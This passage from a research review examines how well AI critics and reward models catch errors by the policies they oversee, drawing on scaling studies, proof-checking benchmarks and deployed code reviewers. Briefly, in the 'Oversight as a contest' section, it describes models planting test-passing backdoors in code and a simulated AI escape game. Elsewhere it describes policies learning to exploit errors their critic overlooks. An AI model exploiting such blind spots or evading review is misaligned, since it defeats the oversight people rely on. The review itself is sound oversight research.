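Their analysis covers rewards for whole answers, so applying it to marked spans takes some guesswork. If it carries over, a critic's worst mistake is to miss an error that the policy makes often. A false alarm on a mediocre answer might do no harm or even help, but one on the best answers would push the policy away from them. As the policy improves and gives more sound answers, a growing share of false alarms will be of the harmful kind. Precision and recall don't distinguish these cases.

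Rewards on spans also give partial credit. Under the Text2Grad scheme, an answer with nine good tokens and one fatal error totals +8, close to the +10 of a perfect answer. Shang and colleagues tested partial credit by training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to follow two instructions at once. One version earned 0.5 for each instruction it followed, and the other earned 1 only for following both. When one instruction was much easier for the model at the start, partial credit could cause it to learn only that one, while the stricter reward could teach both. When the instructions were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work well. In some exceptions, partial credit succeeded and the stricter reward failed. Keeping a strong final reward alongside the span rewards would limit the value of an almost correct answer, but no experiment here tested how strong it should be.

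Shang and colleagues also tried to predict which reward model would train the best policy. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and compared the results with two measures of the reward models' accuracy, the usual one and one that ignores rankings unlikely to do harm. The second measure was usually the better predictor, but its correlation with the policy's improvement stayed below 0.4. Even if developers know how accurate a critic's marks are, they still have to train a policy on them to find out whether they help.

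## Scaling experiments: do critics keep pace with the models they review?

As a policy improves, it makes fewer errors, and those that remain tend to be harder to spot. A critic can therefore get better at finding every kind of error and still catch a smaller share of errors overall. For example, if a policy makes 80 slips and 20 subtle errors in a batch of answers, and its successor makes 20 of each, the share of errors that are subtle rises from 20% to 50%.

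| | Slips caught | Subtle errors caught | All errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy, old critic | 72 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 76% | 24 |
| New policy, old critic | 18 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 55% | 18 |
| New policy, better critic | 19 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 63% | 15 |

The better critic has higher recall than the old one on both kinds of error, yet its overall recall on the new policy is lower than the old critic's was on the old policy. The lower recall matters less because fewer errors are missed in total, but 14 of the 15 missed errors are subtle, and a rater is also unlikely to notice them.

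Testing whether critics keep pace requires measuring their recall on each new policy's errors. Most experiments instead give several critics the same fixed set of errors, which shows only that stronger models make better critics.

### Larger models reviewing their own summaries

Saunders and colleagues (2022) came closest to the right design for testing whether critics keep pace. They trained five models, each more capable than the last, to write summaries and critique them, and had raters judge whether the critiques were helpful. Raters found flaws in more than 85% of the summaries by the weakest models, but in fewer than 70% of those by the strongest.

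The researchers paired critics and policies of different sizes, which separated two opposing effects. For a given critic, summaries by larger models were harder to critique, even among summaries in which raters had found a flaw. Larger critics, however, wrote more helpful critiques of the same policy's summaries. This second effect was stronger when models reviewed their own summaries, so larger models produced helpful self-critiques more often.

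This result covers only flaws that people could recognize. Raters decided which summaries were flawed and which critiques were helpful, and raters working alone missed most of the planted flaws in misleading summaries. If larger models make more errors that raters overlook, summaries with only those errors count as flawless, and the critic's score doesn't drop when it misses them. The measure also doesn't show what share of all flaws the critic found, because a critique needs to identify only one flaw to count as helpful.

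Saunders and colleagues write that they have "no strong reason" to believe the improvement is a fundamental trend. The pattern was similar but less clear on their synthetic tasks, where a program could check every critique. They also did not know whether the improvement would hold under reinforcement learning. Their models learned only by imitation, whereas a policy trained by reinforcement learning can find answers whose flaws its judges tend to miss.

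They also tested whether critiques helped the models revise their own summaries. Revision improved the summaries of large models but did little or nothing for small ones. Revising with a critique worked better than revising without one only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful. Writing eight new summaries and picking the best worked about as well, with roughly the same amount of computation.

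### Measured gaps between judging and explaining

A critic could also fall behind if it learned to recognize more bad answers but not to explain what is wrong with them. The CD gap measures this and is positive when a model's yes-or-no judgements select better answers than its critiques do. Saunders and colleagues found that the gap on summaries was positive and stayed about the same size as models grew. The GD and GC gaps, which compare the model's judgements and critiques with its ordinary answers, were also positive and may have grown slightly. Larger models' critiques therefore became no worse at selecting good summaries, but they did not catch up with the models' judgements.

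On the synthetic tasks, the CD gap was positive for logical formulas but negative for addition and for RACE, a set of reading comprehension questions. A negative gap means that critiques selected better answers than judgements did. The gap may have shrunk on most synthetic tasks as models grew, but it rose on RACE. Critiques there were already close to the best possible, so the judgements probably had more room to improve.

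McAleese and colleagues looked for the same problem in code. Their discriminators got steadily better at recognizing programs with inserted bugs as model size increased, but a discriminator's score didn't reliably predict how well a critic would do. Critics still caught about 54% of the bugs that the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong about. Both models missed the rest, and the experiment doesn't show whether that share would rise or fall with stronger policies.

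### Critic training and a 30-fold increase in computing

Developers can improve a critic by training it specifically for the job or by starting from a larger model. To compare the two, McAleese and colleagues trained critics of several sizes from the GPT-4 family. They plotted how often each critic missed an inserted bug against the computing power used in pre-training, the first and largest stage of a model's training. They did the same for versions of ChatGPT that were only prompted to write a critique. By extending the ChatGPT line, they estimated that ChatGPT would need around 30 times more pre-training computing power to match CriticGPT without its final search.

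The researchers call this extrapolation naive, and it applies only to inserted bugs, which resemble CriticGPT's training data. On natural bugs, the same version of CriticGPT could be more precise than ChatGPT but less comprehensive, so a calculation based on comprehensiveness could come out below 1.

Even if the 30-fold figure were exact, it would measure a critic's initial advantage, not how quickly critics improve. If each new policy used ten times the pre-training of the last, an unchanged critic would lose a 30-fold advantage in about one and a half generations. The developer would then have to train a new critic from a newer model. Encouragingly, raters preferred the trained critics at every size tested, which suggests that training would help the next critic too.

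### Errors by stronger models

*Hard2Verify* tests how critics perform on recent problems rather than older ones. Its 80 problems come from mathematics competitions held mostly in 2024 or later, and its solutions come from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which were leading models in 2025. Experts spent more than 500 hours marking every step, counting a step as wrong if it was false, insufficiently justified or based on an earlier mistake.

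Hard2Verify tests 29 critics and process reward models. Its main score, like that of ProcessBench, combines the share of correct work accepted with the share of faulty work caught. At finding the first wrong step, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on the older ProcessBench and 37.3 on Hard2Verify, while Llama 3.3 70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5. Stronger policies explain only part of these drops, because Hard2Verify also has harder problems and strict marking.

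Weaker critics fail mainly by approving almost everything. The table shows how four models judged single steps, with rates calculated from their reported scores.

| Critic | Correct steps accepted (%) | Wrong steps caught (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88 | 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97 | 44 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98 | 14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98 | 10 |

GPT-5 did best overall, with both rates at about 79% or higher. Seed-OSS-36B, a weaker critic and an open model from ByteDance, missed a subtle error when it approved a step in which Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that two polynomials were identical after showing only that they were equal at a single point.

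Comparing the three policies controls better for problem difficulty, since all three worked from the same pool. The critics most easily caught errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest prover of the three. As a critic, Claude Sonnet 4 had particular trouble finding errors in the stronger models' work. These results support the assumption that better policies make subtler errors.

The benchmark's researchers also suggest that critics may not need to be as powerful as the models they review, because for most problems, the share of steps a model judged correctly was higher than the share it had written correctly. But this is a low bar, since a critic can match the share of correctly written steps without catching any errors. If 60% of a solution's steps are correct, a critic that approves every step judges 60% of them correctly.

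### Writing proofs and checking them

More recently, Kong and colleagues tested models on both writing and checking advanced proofs. A critic they trained themselves graded the proofs for the two writing columns.

| Model | Undergraduate proofs (score) | Doctoral-level proofs (score) | Flawed proofs rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest reasoning setting) | 64.5 | 48.9 | 73.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0 | 40.0 | 37.9 |
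| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 40.0 | 70.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.0 | 26.7 | 65.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.5 | 17.8 | 49.0 |

GPT-5.5 was better than GPT-5.2 at both writing and critiquing proofs, but a model that writes better proofs is not always a better critic. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote better undergraduate proofs than DeepSeek-V4-Pro but rejected only about half as many flawed ones.

Kong and colleagues also compared the two skills on 31 doctoral-level problems that appeared in both tests. Across 11 models and settings, better provers scored higher at rejecting flawed proofs (a rank correlation of 0.78, where 1 means the same order). They tended to score lower at accepting sound ones (−0.49), though with so few models that could be chance. The correlation with the combined score was 0.21. Better provers may therefore catch more errors partly because they apply a stricter standard, rather than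 because they are better at telling sound proofs from flawed ones.

Specialized training can make up for a large difference in general ability. Kong and colleagues trained their critic from Intern-S2-Preview-35B, which scored only 27.0 and 16.7 on the two sets of writing problems. With eight passes per proof, the trained critic beat GPT-5.5 on held-out proofs, accepting 79.4% of sound proofs against 63.2% and rejecting 85.0% of flawed ones against 80.0%.

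This is the best evidence that a weaker model can usefully review a stronger one's work. But the test used only 94 proofs, chosen partly because the critic's starting model had given inconsistent verdicts on them. The trained critic had not seen these proofs before, but it may have seen some of the problems. Training also required about 2,000 expert annotations, and the developer may have to collect a fresh set when a new policy starts making different errors.

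### Errors shared by critic and policy

A critic built from the same model as the policy may lack the same knowledge and accept the same bad argument. A second critic helps only if it catches errors the first one misses. If each critic misses 30% of errors, 9% get past both when their misses are independent, and 30% when they miss the same errors.

In the Hard2Verify tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in those of the other two models. GPT-5 also had the most trouble with Gemini's errors, so they may have been harder to find. To show that Gemini is particularly weak at finding its own errors, researchers would have to show that its recall falls more on its own solutions than other critics' recall does on those same solutions.

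The evidence is clearer that Gemini treats correct work differently depending on which model wrote it. It accepted 93% of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85% of those in GPT-5's. It may follow arguments in its own style more easily, or it may be biased toward its own work. Either would matter when a critic ranks answers from several models.

Critics can also miss kinds of errors that they rarely make themselves. In the tests by Kong and colleagues, only 2 of GPT-5.5's 94 failed proofs were rejected for structural errors, such as an incomplete argument. As a critic, GPT-5.5 accepted 112 flawed proofs, 25 of which had structural errors. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because the accepted proofs came from several models.

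### More computing for the critic

DeepSeekMath-V2 tries to keep a critic ahead of a policy that is improving. The critic reviews each new proof repeatedly, and those reviews supply labels for training the next critic. The new critic should then find in one pass errors that the old one found only occasionally. Shao and colleagues present this as a way to keep proof checking ahead of proof writing.

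The evidence depends heavily on who did the grading:

| Test | Main result | Who graded the proofs |
|---|---|---|
| 91 problems at the level of a Chinese school competition | Better than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five areas of mathematics | DeepSeek's final critic, by majority vote of 8 reviews |
| 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad | Proofs improved with repeated revision | The same critic, by majority vote of 32 reviews |
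| Three competitions with 24 problems | 20 problems fully solved, including 11 of 12 from the Putnam competition | Mathematical experts |
| 60 problems from IMO-ProofBench | Better than Google's Deep Think on the easier half and competitive on the harder half | Experts working for DeepSeek, following the benchmark's guidelines |

The first two results are weak evidence. DeepSeek trained its policy to satisfy successive versions of this critic, while the competing models had no such training. If the critic consistently misses some kind of error, DeepSeek's policy is the most likely to have learned to make it.

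The human grading is more persuasive, but it covers only the final system, and the paper doesn't say that the competition graders were independent of the company. Shao and colleagues also don't report what share of errors the critic caught in each round of training, which is needed to show that it kept pace.

DeepSeek's critic and policy were also closely related. In each round the policy started from the newly trained critic, and from the second round onward the critic started from a model that combined both models' skills. The critic therefore inherited any general improvement in the policy's mathematics, but it could also have inherited the policy's misconceptions, which repeated reviews would not reveal.

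The benefit of extra computing power depends on how a critic uses it. In the Hard2Verify tests, letting models reason for longer, by moving from the lowest to the highest reasoning setting, raised the score for judging steps from 61.5 to 74.6 for gpt-oss-120B and from about 76 to 85.8 for GPT-5. But a majority vote of up to 16 short reviews by gpt-oss-20B was hardly better than a single short review.

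The researchers suggest that checking a solution is a sequential task, so several hurried reviews can't replace a careful one. The voting rule may also be responsible, because a majority vote discards an error that appears in only a few reviews.

### Oversight as a contest

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) study more generally how skill at overseeing a model grows compared with skill at evading oversight. They had language models play four games and gave each model separate Elo ratings for the two roles. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, an overseer rated E_G beats an opponent rated E_H with probability 1/(1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)), so an overseer rated 400 points lower than its opponent wins about 9% of the time.

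They then compared these ratings with the models' general ability, measured by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. The last column below gives their estimate of how often oversight would succeed if the opponent's general rating were 400 points higher than the overseer's. The estimate allows for a chain of increasingly strong overseers, each of which must succeed.

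| Game | Overseer's skill as models improve | Opponent's skill as models improve | Estimated success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging a debate | Rises | Stays level | 51.7 |
| Finding a liar in the party game Mafia | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5 |
| Detecting a hidden backdoor in code | Rises slightly | Rises steeply | 10.0 |
| Stopping an AI's escape in a simulated story | Rises | Stays roughly level | 9.4 |

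The debate figure is barely better than guessing, since a judge who picked at random would be right half the time.

The backdoor game is closest to a critic's job. One model adds a hidden fault to a Python program, and another decides whether the program looks suspicious. The program must still pass its normal tests but give a wrong answer on a chosen input. Stronger attackers won more often mainly because more of their backdoors worked. Once a backdoor worked, a stronger attacker was not noticeably more likely to get it past the reviewer, which is mildly encouraging.

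The 10% estimate should be treated cautiously. In the games played, even the strongest attackers did not clearly win more than half the time against the weakest reviewers, so the estimate appears to depend on extending the fitted trends. The attackers were also instructed to deceive, unlike an ordinary policy that makes a mistake.

The framework is still useful for showing why rates of improvement matter. Suppose a critic starts with a 200-point advantage over an equally capable policy. Each extra point of general ability adds 1 point to the policy's skill at producing errors that escape notice, but only half a point to the critic's skill at finding them. The critic's skill rises throughout, but the share of errors it catches falls from 76% at the start to 50% after both models gain 400 points of general ability, and to 24% after they gain 800.

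### Conditions for keeping pace

Critics could keep pace with policies because they can benefit from the same progress. A developer can build each critic from the newest model, train it specifically to find errors and give it more time per answer than the policy had. To continue training critics this way, the developer needs new examples of the current policy's errors, labelled by something more reliable than the critic. Tests can label errors in some programs, and experts can label them in some proofs. Repeated reviews by the critic can provide more labels, but only for errors it finds at least occasionally.

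The argument against critics is that training removes only the errors they catch. The problem is worst when the critic supplies the policy's reward, because the policy then gains from any flaw the critic overlooks. If raters miss the same flaw, it won't appear in the next critic's training data or lower the critic's measured recall. This argument is strongest for long answers without tests, where expert review is slow and a mistake may go unnoticed for months.

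A critic can be far more capable than the policy it reviews and still be poor at recognizing when nothing important went wrong. In the agent experiments by Shen and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra reported mistakes in most of the successful runs by a much smaller model.

A direct test of whether critics keep pace would follow several generations of a policy trained with a critic's help. At each generation, researchers would measure the critic's recall and false alarms on the policy's new outputs, using tests, formal proofs or experts who had not seen the critiques. They would also compare a critic retrained each time with one that stays fixed. Saunders and colleagues compared models of different sizes but did not use reinforcement learning. Shao and colleagues trained successive critics and policies but did not publish the critic's recall at each round.

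## Observations of critics in use

People already use critics on real training data, in software companies, and in automated systems that write proofs. These uses reveal practical problems that may not appear in short experiments. But they rarely have a comparison group, and nobody knows how many errors the critics miss.

### "Flawless" training data

McAleese and colleagues had contractors recheck ChatGPT training answers that had been rated "flawless". The contractors substantially lowered the rating in 24% of reviews with a critique and 6% of those without one.

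Both the answers and the reviewing conditions differed between these figures, so they don't show that critiques made reviewers four times as likely to find a problem. The 24% covers only answers in which the critic had named a problem. If the critic picked out the worse answers, an unaided contractor would also have found problems in more than 6% of them. The contractors had also read the critique, which may have led them to notice real errors or accept false ones. The paper's claim that critics found hundreds of errors in this data depends on the same contractors' judgements.

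The paper also doesn't give the share of answers in which the critic named a problem, which determines how many problems the procedure finds overall. If the critic flagged 250 of 1,000 answers, contractors would lower the ratings of 60. An unaided second review of all 1,000 would lower the same number, so the critic's benefit would be 750 fewer reviews. If the critic flagged 750 answers and contractors lowered ratings at the same rate, they would lower 180. To separate the effect of flagging answers from the effect of showing critiques, contractors would have to review both flagged and unflagged answers, with and without critiques, and someone else would have to check the problems they reported.

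### Critics in OpenAI's rating pipeline

In June 2024, OpenAI announced that it was beginning to integrate models like CriticGPT into the process people use to rate answers for RLHF. It doesn't appear to have reported since then whether its raters used them routinely.

The closest thing to a report of CriticGPT in use is *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a December 2025 post by Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues. Trębacz also worked on CriticGPT. The post describes CriticGPT as an influence on OpenAI's newer code reviewer but says that it "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". CriticGPT read short pieces of code and couldn't open the other files in a project. The remark is about code review in software projects, so it doesn't settle whether CriticGPT was good enough to help raters.

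The post says that OpenAI uses automated checks when it trains models to write code. These checks are meant to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if they also raise false alarms, and can use extra information about the task. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, argued that precision matters more than recall for rewards on marked spans. OpenAI gives no data showing which choice trains a better policy.

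### OpenAI's code reviewer

For the reviewer that developers see, OpenAI puts precision first. The reviewer examines pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues check before adding them to the shared code. It can read the whole project and run code. Trębacz and colleagues want it to make only comments whose expected benefit exceeds their cost:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

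Suppose a bug would take 60 minutes to repair later, checking a critic's comment about it takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm does another 10 minutes' worth of damage. The comment is worth making if it has more than about a 21% chance of being right. A comment on a typo that would take 3 minutes to fix later isn't worth making even if it is certain to be right, because checking it takes 5 minutes.

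Checking can take far more than 5 minutes. In a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025), Trębacz describes a reviewer comment on her own code that she at first thought was wrong, but found to be right after an hour of investigation. She adds that even the very experienced engineers OpenAI hired to evaluate the reviewer found it hard to judge comments on code they didn't maintain. Both observations count against the assumption that a person can easily check an error that a critic has pointed out.

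Within OpenAI, authors change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The rate is 46% for pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 53% for those written by people. Trębacz and colleagues take the similar rates as a sign that oversight of Codex hasn't meaningfully weakened. But the reviewer and Codex use the same underlying model, and an error they both miss produces no comment, so the rate could stay the same even if the reviewer missed most of Codex's errors.

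The post tests recall only on problems that an earlier version of the reviewer had found and people had confirmed, so errors that the earlier version missed are excluded. The newer reviewer found many of these problems again even with a small computing budget. Its recall was higher on human-written code than on Codex's code, where it also fell faster as the budget shrank.

OpenAI also reports that fewer pull requests now need bug fixes after developers accept them. This is more relevant to missed errors, but the post gives no figures or comparison group. The post also warns that teams could treat a review without complaints as a guarantee of safety, and Trębacz says in her talk that people have started to rely on the reviewer this way.

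### How often developers act on comments

Other organizations publish similar rates but count different things. *BitsAI-CR* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer that more than 12,000 people at ByteDance use each week. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) studies a review bot at the manufacturer Beko. The largest of these studies, *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), covers 54,713 comments by three coding agents in 341 public Python projects on GitHub.

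*From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) is the source for Google's figure in the table and cites the original work. Atlassian's figure comes from ZenML's *AI-Driven Code Review Agent Reduces PR Cycle Time by 30.8%* (2026), a second-hand summary of Atlassian's own evaluation.

| Reviewer | What counts as a response | Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, internal | The author changes the code | 52.7 |
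| ByteDance, code in the Go language | Someone later changes a flagged line | 26.7 |
| Google's AutoCommenter | Developers resolve the comment (estimate) | About 40 |
| Atlassian's Rovo Dev | The comment leads to a code change | 38.7 |
| Beko's CodeReviewBot | Developers accept the comment | 73.8 |
| Copilot on GitHub | Someone marks the discussion as resolved | 72.9 |
| Cursor on GitHub | Same | 67.2 |
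| Codex on GitHub | Same | 54.8 |

Readers can't use the table to rank the reviewers by accuracy. Even the three on GitHub, which share a definition, comment on different things. About 88% of the resolved comments by Codex and Cursor concerned code that did the wrong thing, compared with 18% for Copilot, which often suggested better documentation or another way to write the code. For comparison, developers changed 35% to 46% of the code that ByteDance's human reviewers flagged.

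A change to a flagged line doesn't prove that the developer fixed the problem. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) gives the example of a function that should reject zero and negative quantities but accepts −3. If a developer only reformats the flagged line, the line counts as changed, but the bug remains. A later revision might reject negative numbers but still accept zero.

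Alenezi tested this on 441 problems in artificial revision histories, where software could check whether each problem was still present. A rule based on changed lines counted the problem as resolved in 72.9% of the cases where it was still present. The programs were small and built for the test, so the figure doesn't estimate ByteDance's error rate, and its match with Copilot's rate is a coincidence.

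An unresolved comment isn't necessarily a false alarm either. Cynthia and colleagues examined 470 discussions of comments that nobody had marked as resolved:

| Developer's reply | Discussions | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the comment or had fixed the problem | 114 | 24 |
| The code was intentional | 112 | 24 |
| The comment was wrong | 67 | 14 |
| Disputed or questioned the comment | 39 | 8 |
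| Other replies | 138 | 29 |

In one of the "other" cases, an agent warned about invalid input, and the developer replied that the check was already four lines above. But these discussions may not be typical, because about 93% of unresolved comments got no reply. Developers may have ignored those comments because they were wrong, unimportant or too numerous.

Reports conflict on how critics affect speed. ZenML reports that the median time to complete a pull request at Atlassian fell by 30.8%. At Beko, the average time rose from 5 hours 52 minutes before the bot was introduced to 8 hours 20 minutes afterward. Developers may have spent the extra time fixing real problems or dealing with useless comments, and other changes at the company may also have contributed.

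### Why companies put precision first

ByteDance made the same choice as OpenAI. Sun and colleagues found that developers who received many comments tended to ignore all of them, and that early wrong comments damaged trust in the system. ByteDance therefore uses one model to find problems and a second to discard doubtful comments. In one case, the first model produced a comment asking a developer to remove an underscore from the name `basicInfoInstantHome`, which has no underscore.

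On 1,397 code samples, the second model raised precision from 57.0% to 65.6% but lowered recall from 45.5% to 39.8%. A language model judged whether the comments were correct, so these figures are approximate. In use, where staff checked a sample of comments, precision rose from about 25% to a peak of 75% over 18 weeks.

For the first ten weeks, developers changed only about 15% of the Go code that the system flagged, even though the precision of its comments was rising. The rate reached 26.7% after ByteDance added rules and later removed those that performed poorly. Removing a rule whose comments developers ignore raises the rate even though the system finds no additional errors.

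Optimizing for this rate could also favor comments on less serious errors. Developers changed the flagged code after 31.5% of comments on spelling but only 11.5% of comments on SQL injection, a serious security weakness. The 11.5% figure is uncertain because fewer than 1 in 1,000 comments were about SQL injection.

Users complain about false alarms and nitpicks. In a survey of 137 ByteDance users, 10.9% mentioned incorrect comments and 12.4% mentioned correct but unnecessary ones. At Ericsson, developers who assessed reviews of ten pieces of code criticized some of the reviews as irrelevant, completely wrong or too long, according to *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025).

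These figures don't measure how many errors the reviewers miss. Suppose some code contains 100 errors. One reviewer makes 10 comments, 8 of which lead developers to fix a real error. Another makes 100 comments, 50 of which lead to such fixes. The first has the higher response rate, 80% against 50%, but it finds only 8% of the errors. Companies can't calculate the share of errors a reviewer finds, because they don't know the total. Sun and colleagues point out that some defects appear only after software has been in use for a long time.

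### Proof search without a human check

In automated proof search, there is no developer who might reject a critic's bad comment. In *VIVA LA VIDA*, Xu, Zheng and Han (2026) built a system to work on an open problem about error-correcting codes. One model writes a proof attempt, and three critics, based on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, must all approve it. The three recorded runs lasted 186 hours in total and cost $5,694.

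Twelve attempts reached the critics, and none passed. But in ten of them, the Claude critic returned either an error or a response that the software couldn't read. The software recorded each of these failures as a rejection, so even a perfect attempt would have failed. Nothing alerted the researchers during the runs, because these results looked the same as real rejections. Recording "no answer" separately and asking the critic again would have avoided this.

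The critics also disagreed about three attempts that claimed to solve the open problem, which Gemini approved and GPT rejected. A system with Gemini as its only critic would have reported a solution three times. No expert checked these attempts, so the case for using several critics depends on whether GPT was right.

A more unusual problem arose in the system's library of lemmas, short mathematical results that it extracted from both proof attempts and critiques for later use. Of the 93 lemmas it added, 24 came from critiques of rejected attempts. One critique corrected a calculation by showing that an equation gave 4/9 instead of 5/8. The library stored this correction as a lemma without recording that it came from a rebuttal. The arithmetic was correct, but a later prover could mistake the lemma for an established fact about the open problem.

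Of the library's 1,469 answers to provers, 174 cited at least one lemma taken from a critique. Xu and colleagues didn't test whether these lemmas made later proofs worse. The other 69 lemmas came from proof attempts, none of which had passed all three critics, so they weren't necessarily more reliable.

While building a system for research mathematics, An, Ye and colleagues (*QED*, 2026) found that a single critic repeatedly missed critical issues when told to check the problem statement, citations, logical structure and every step. A critic also often missed subtle flaws in proofs by the same model, even when it couldn't see the prover's earlier reasoning. They don't say how often either problem occurred.

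The solution was to divide the work between critics. One critic compares the claim with the original problem word by word, checks the citations and examines the overall structure. Another critic then checks each step, but only if the proof passes the first review. The comparison matters because provers sometimes changed a condition or proved only a special case, which could give a valid proof of the wrong statement.

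Using GPT-5.5, the critics accepted 17 of 214 proof attempts, and experts confirmed all 17. Because the experts examined work that the critics had approved, this is direct evidence about missed errors, which the code review figures don't provide. If the 17 proofs were independent, the result would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 16% among accepted proofs. They probably weren't fully independent, since the system solved only five research projects. The paper doesn't report an expert check of the 197 rejected attempts, so the number of sound proofs among them is unknown.
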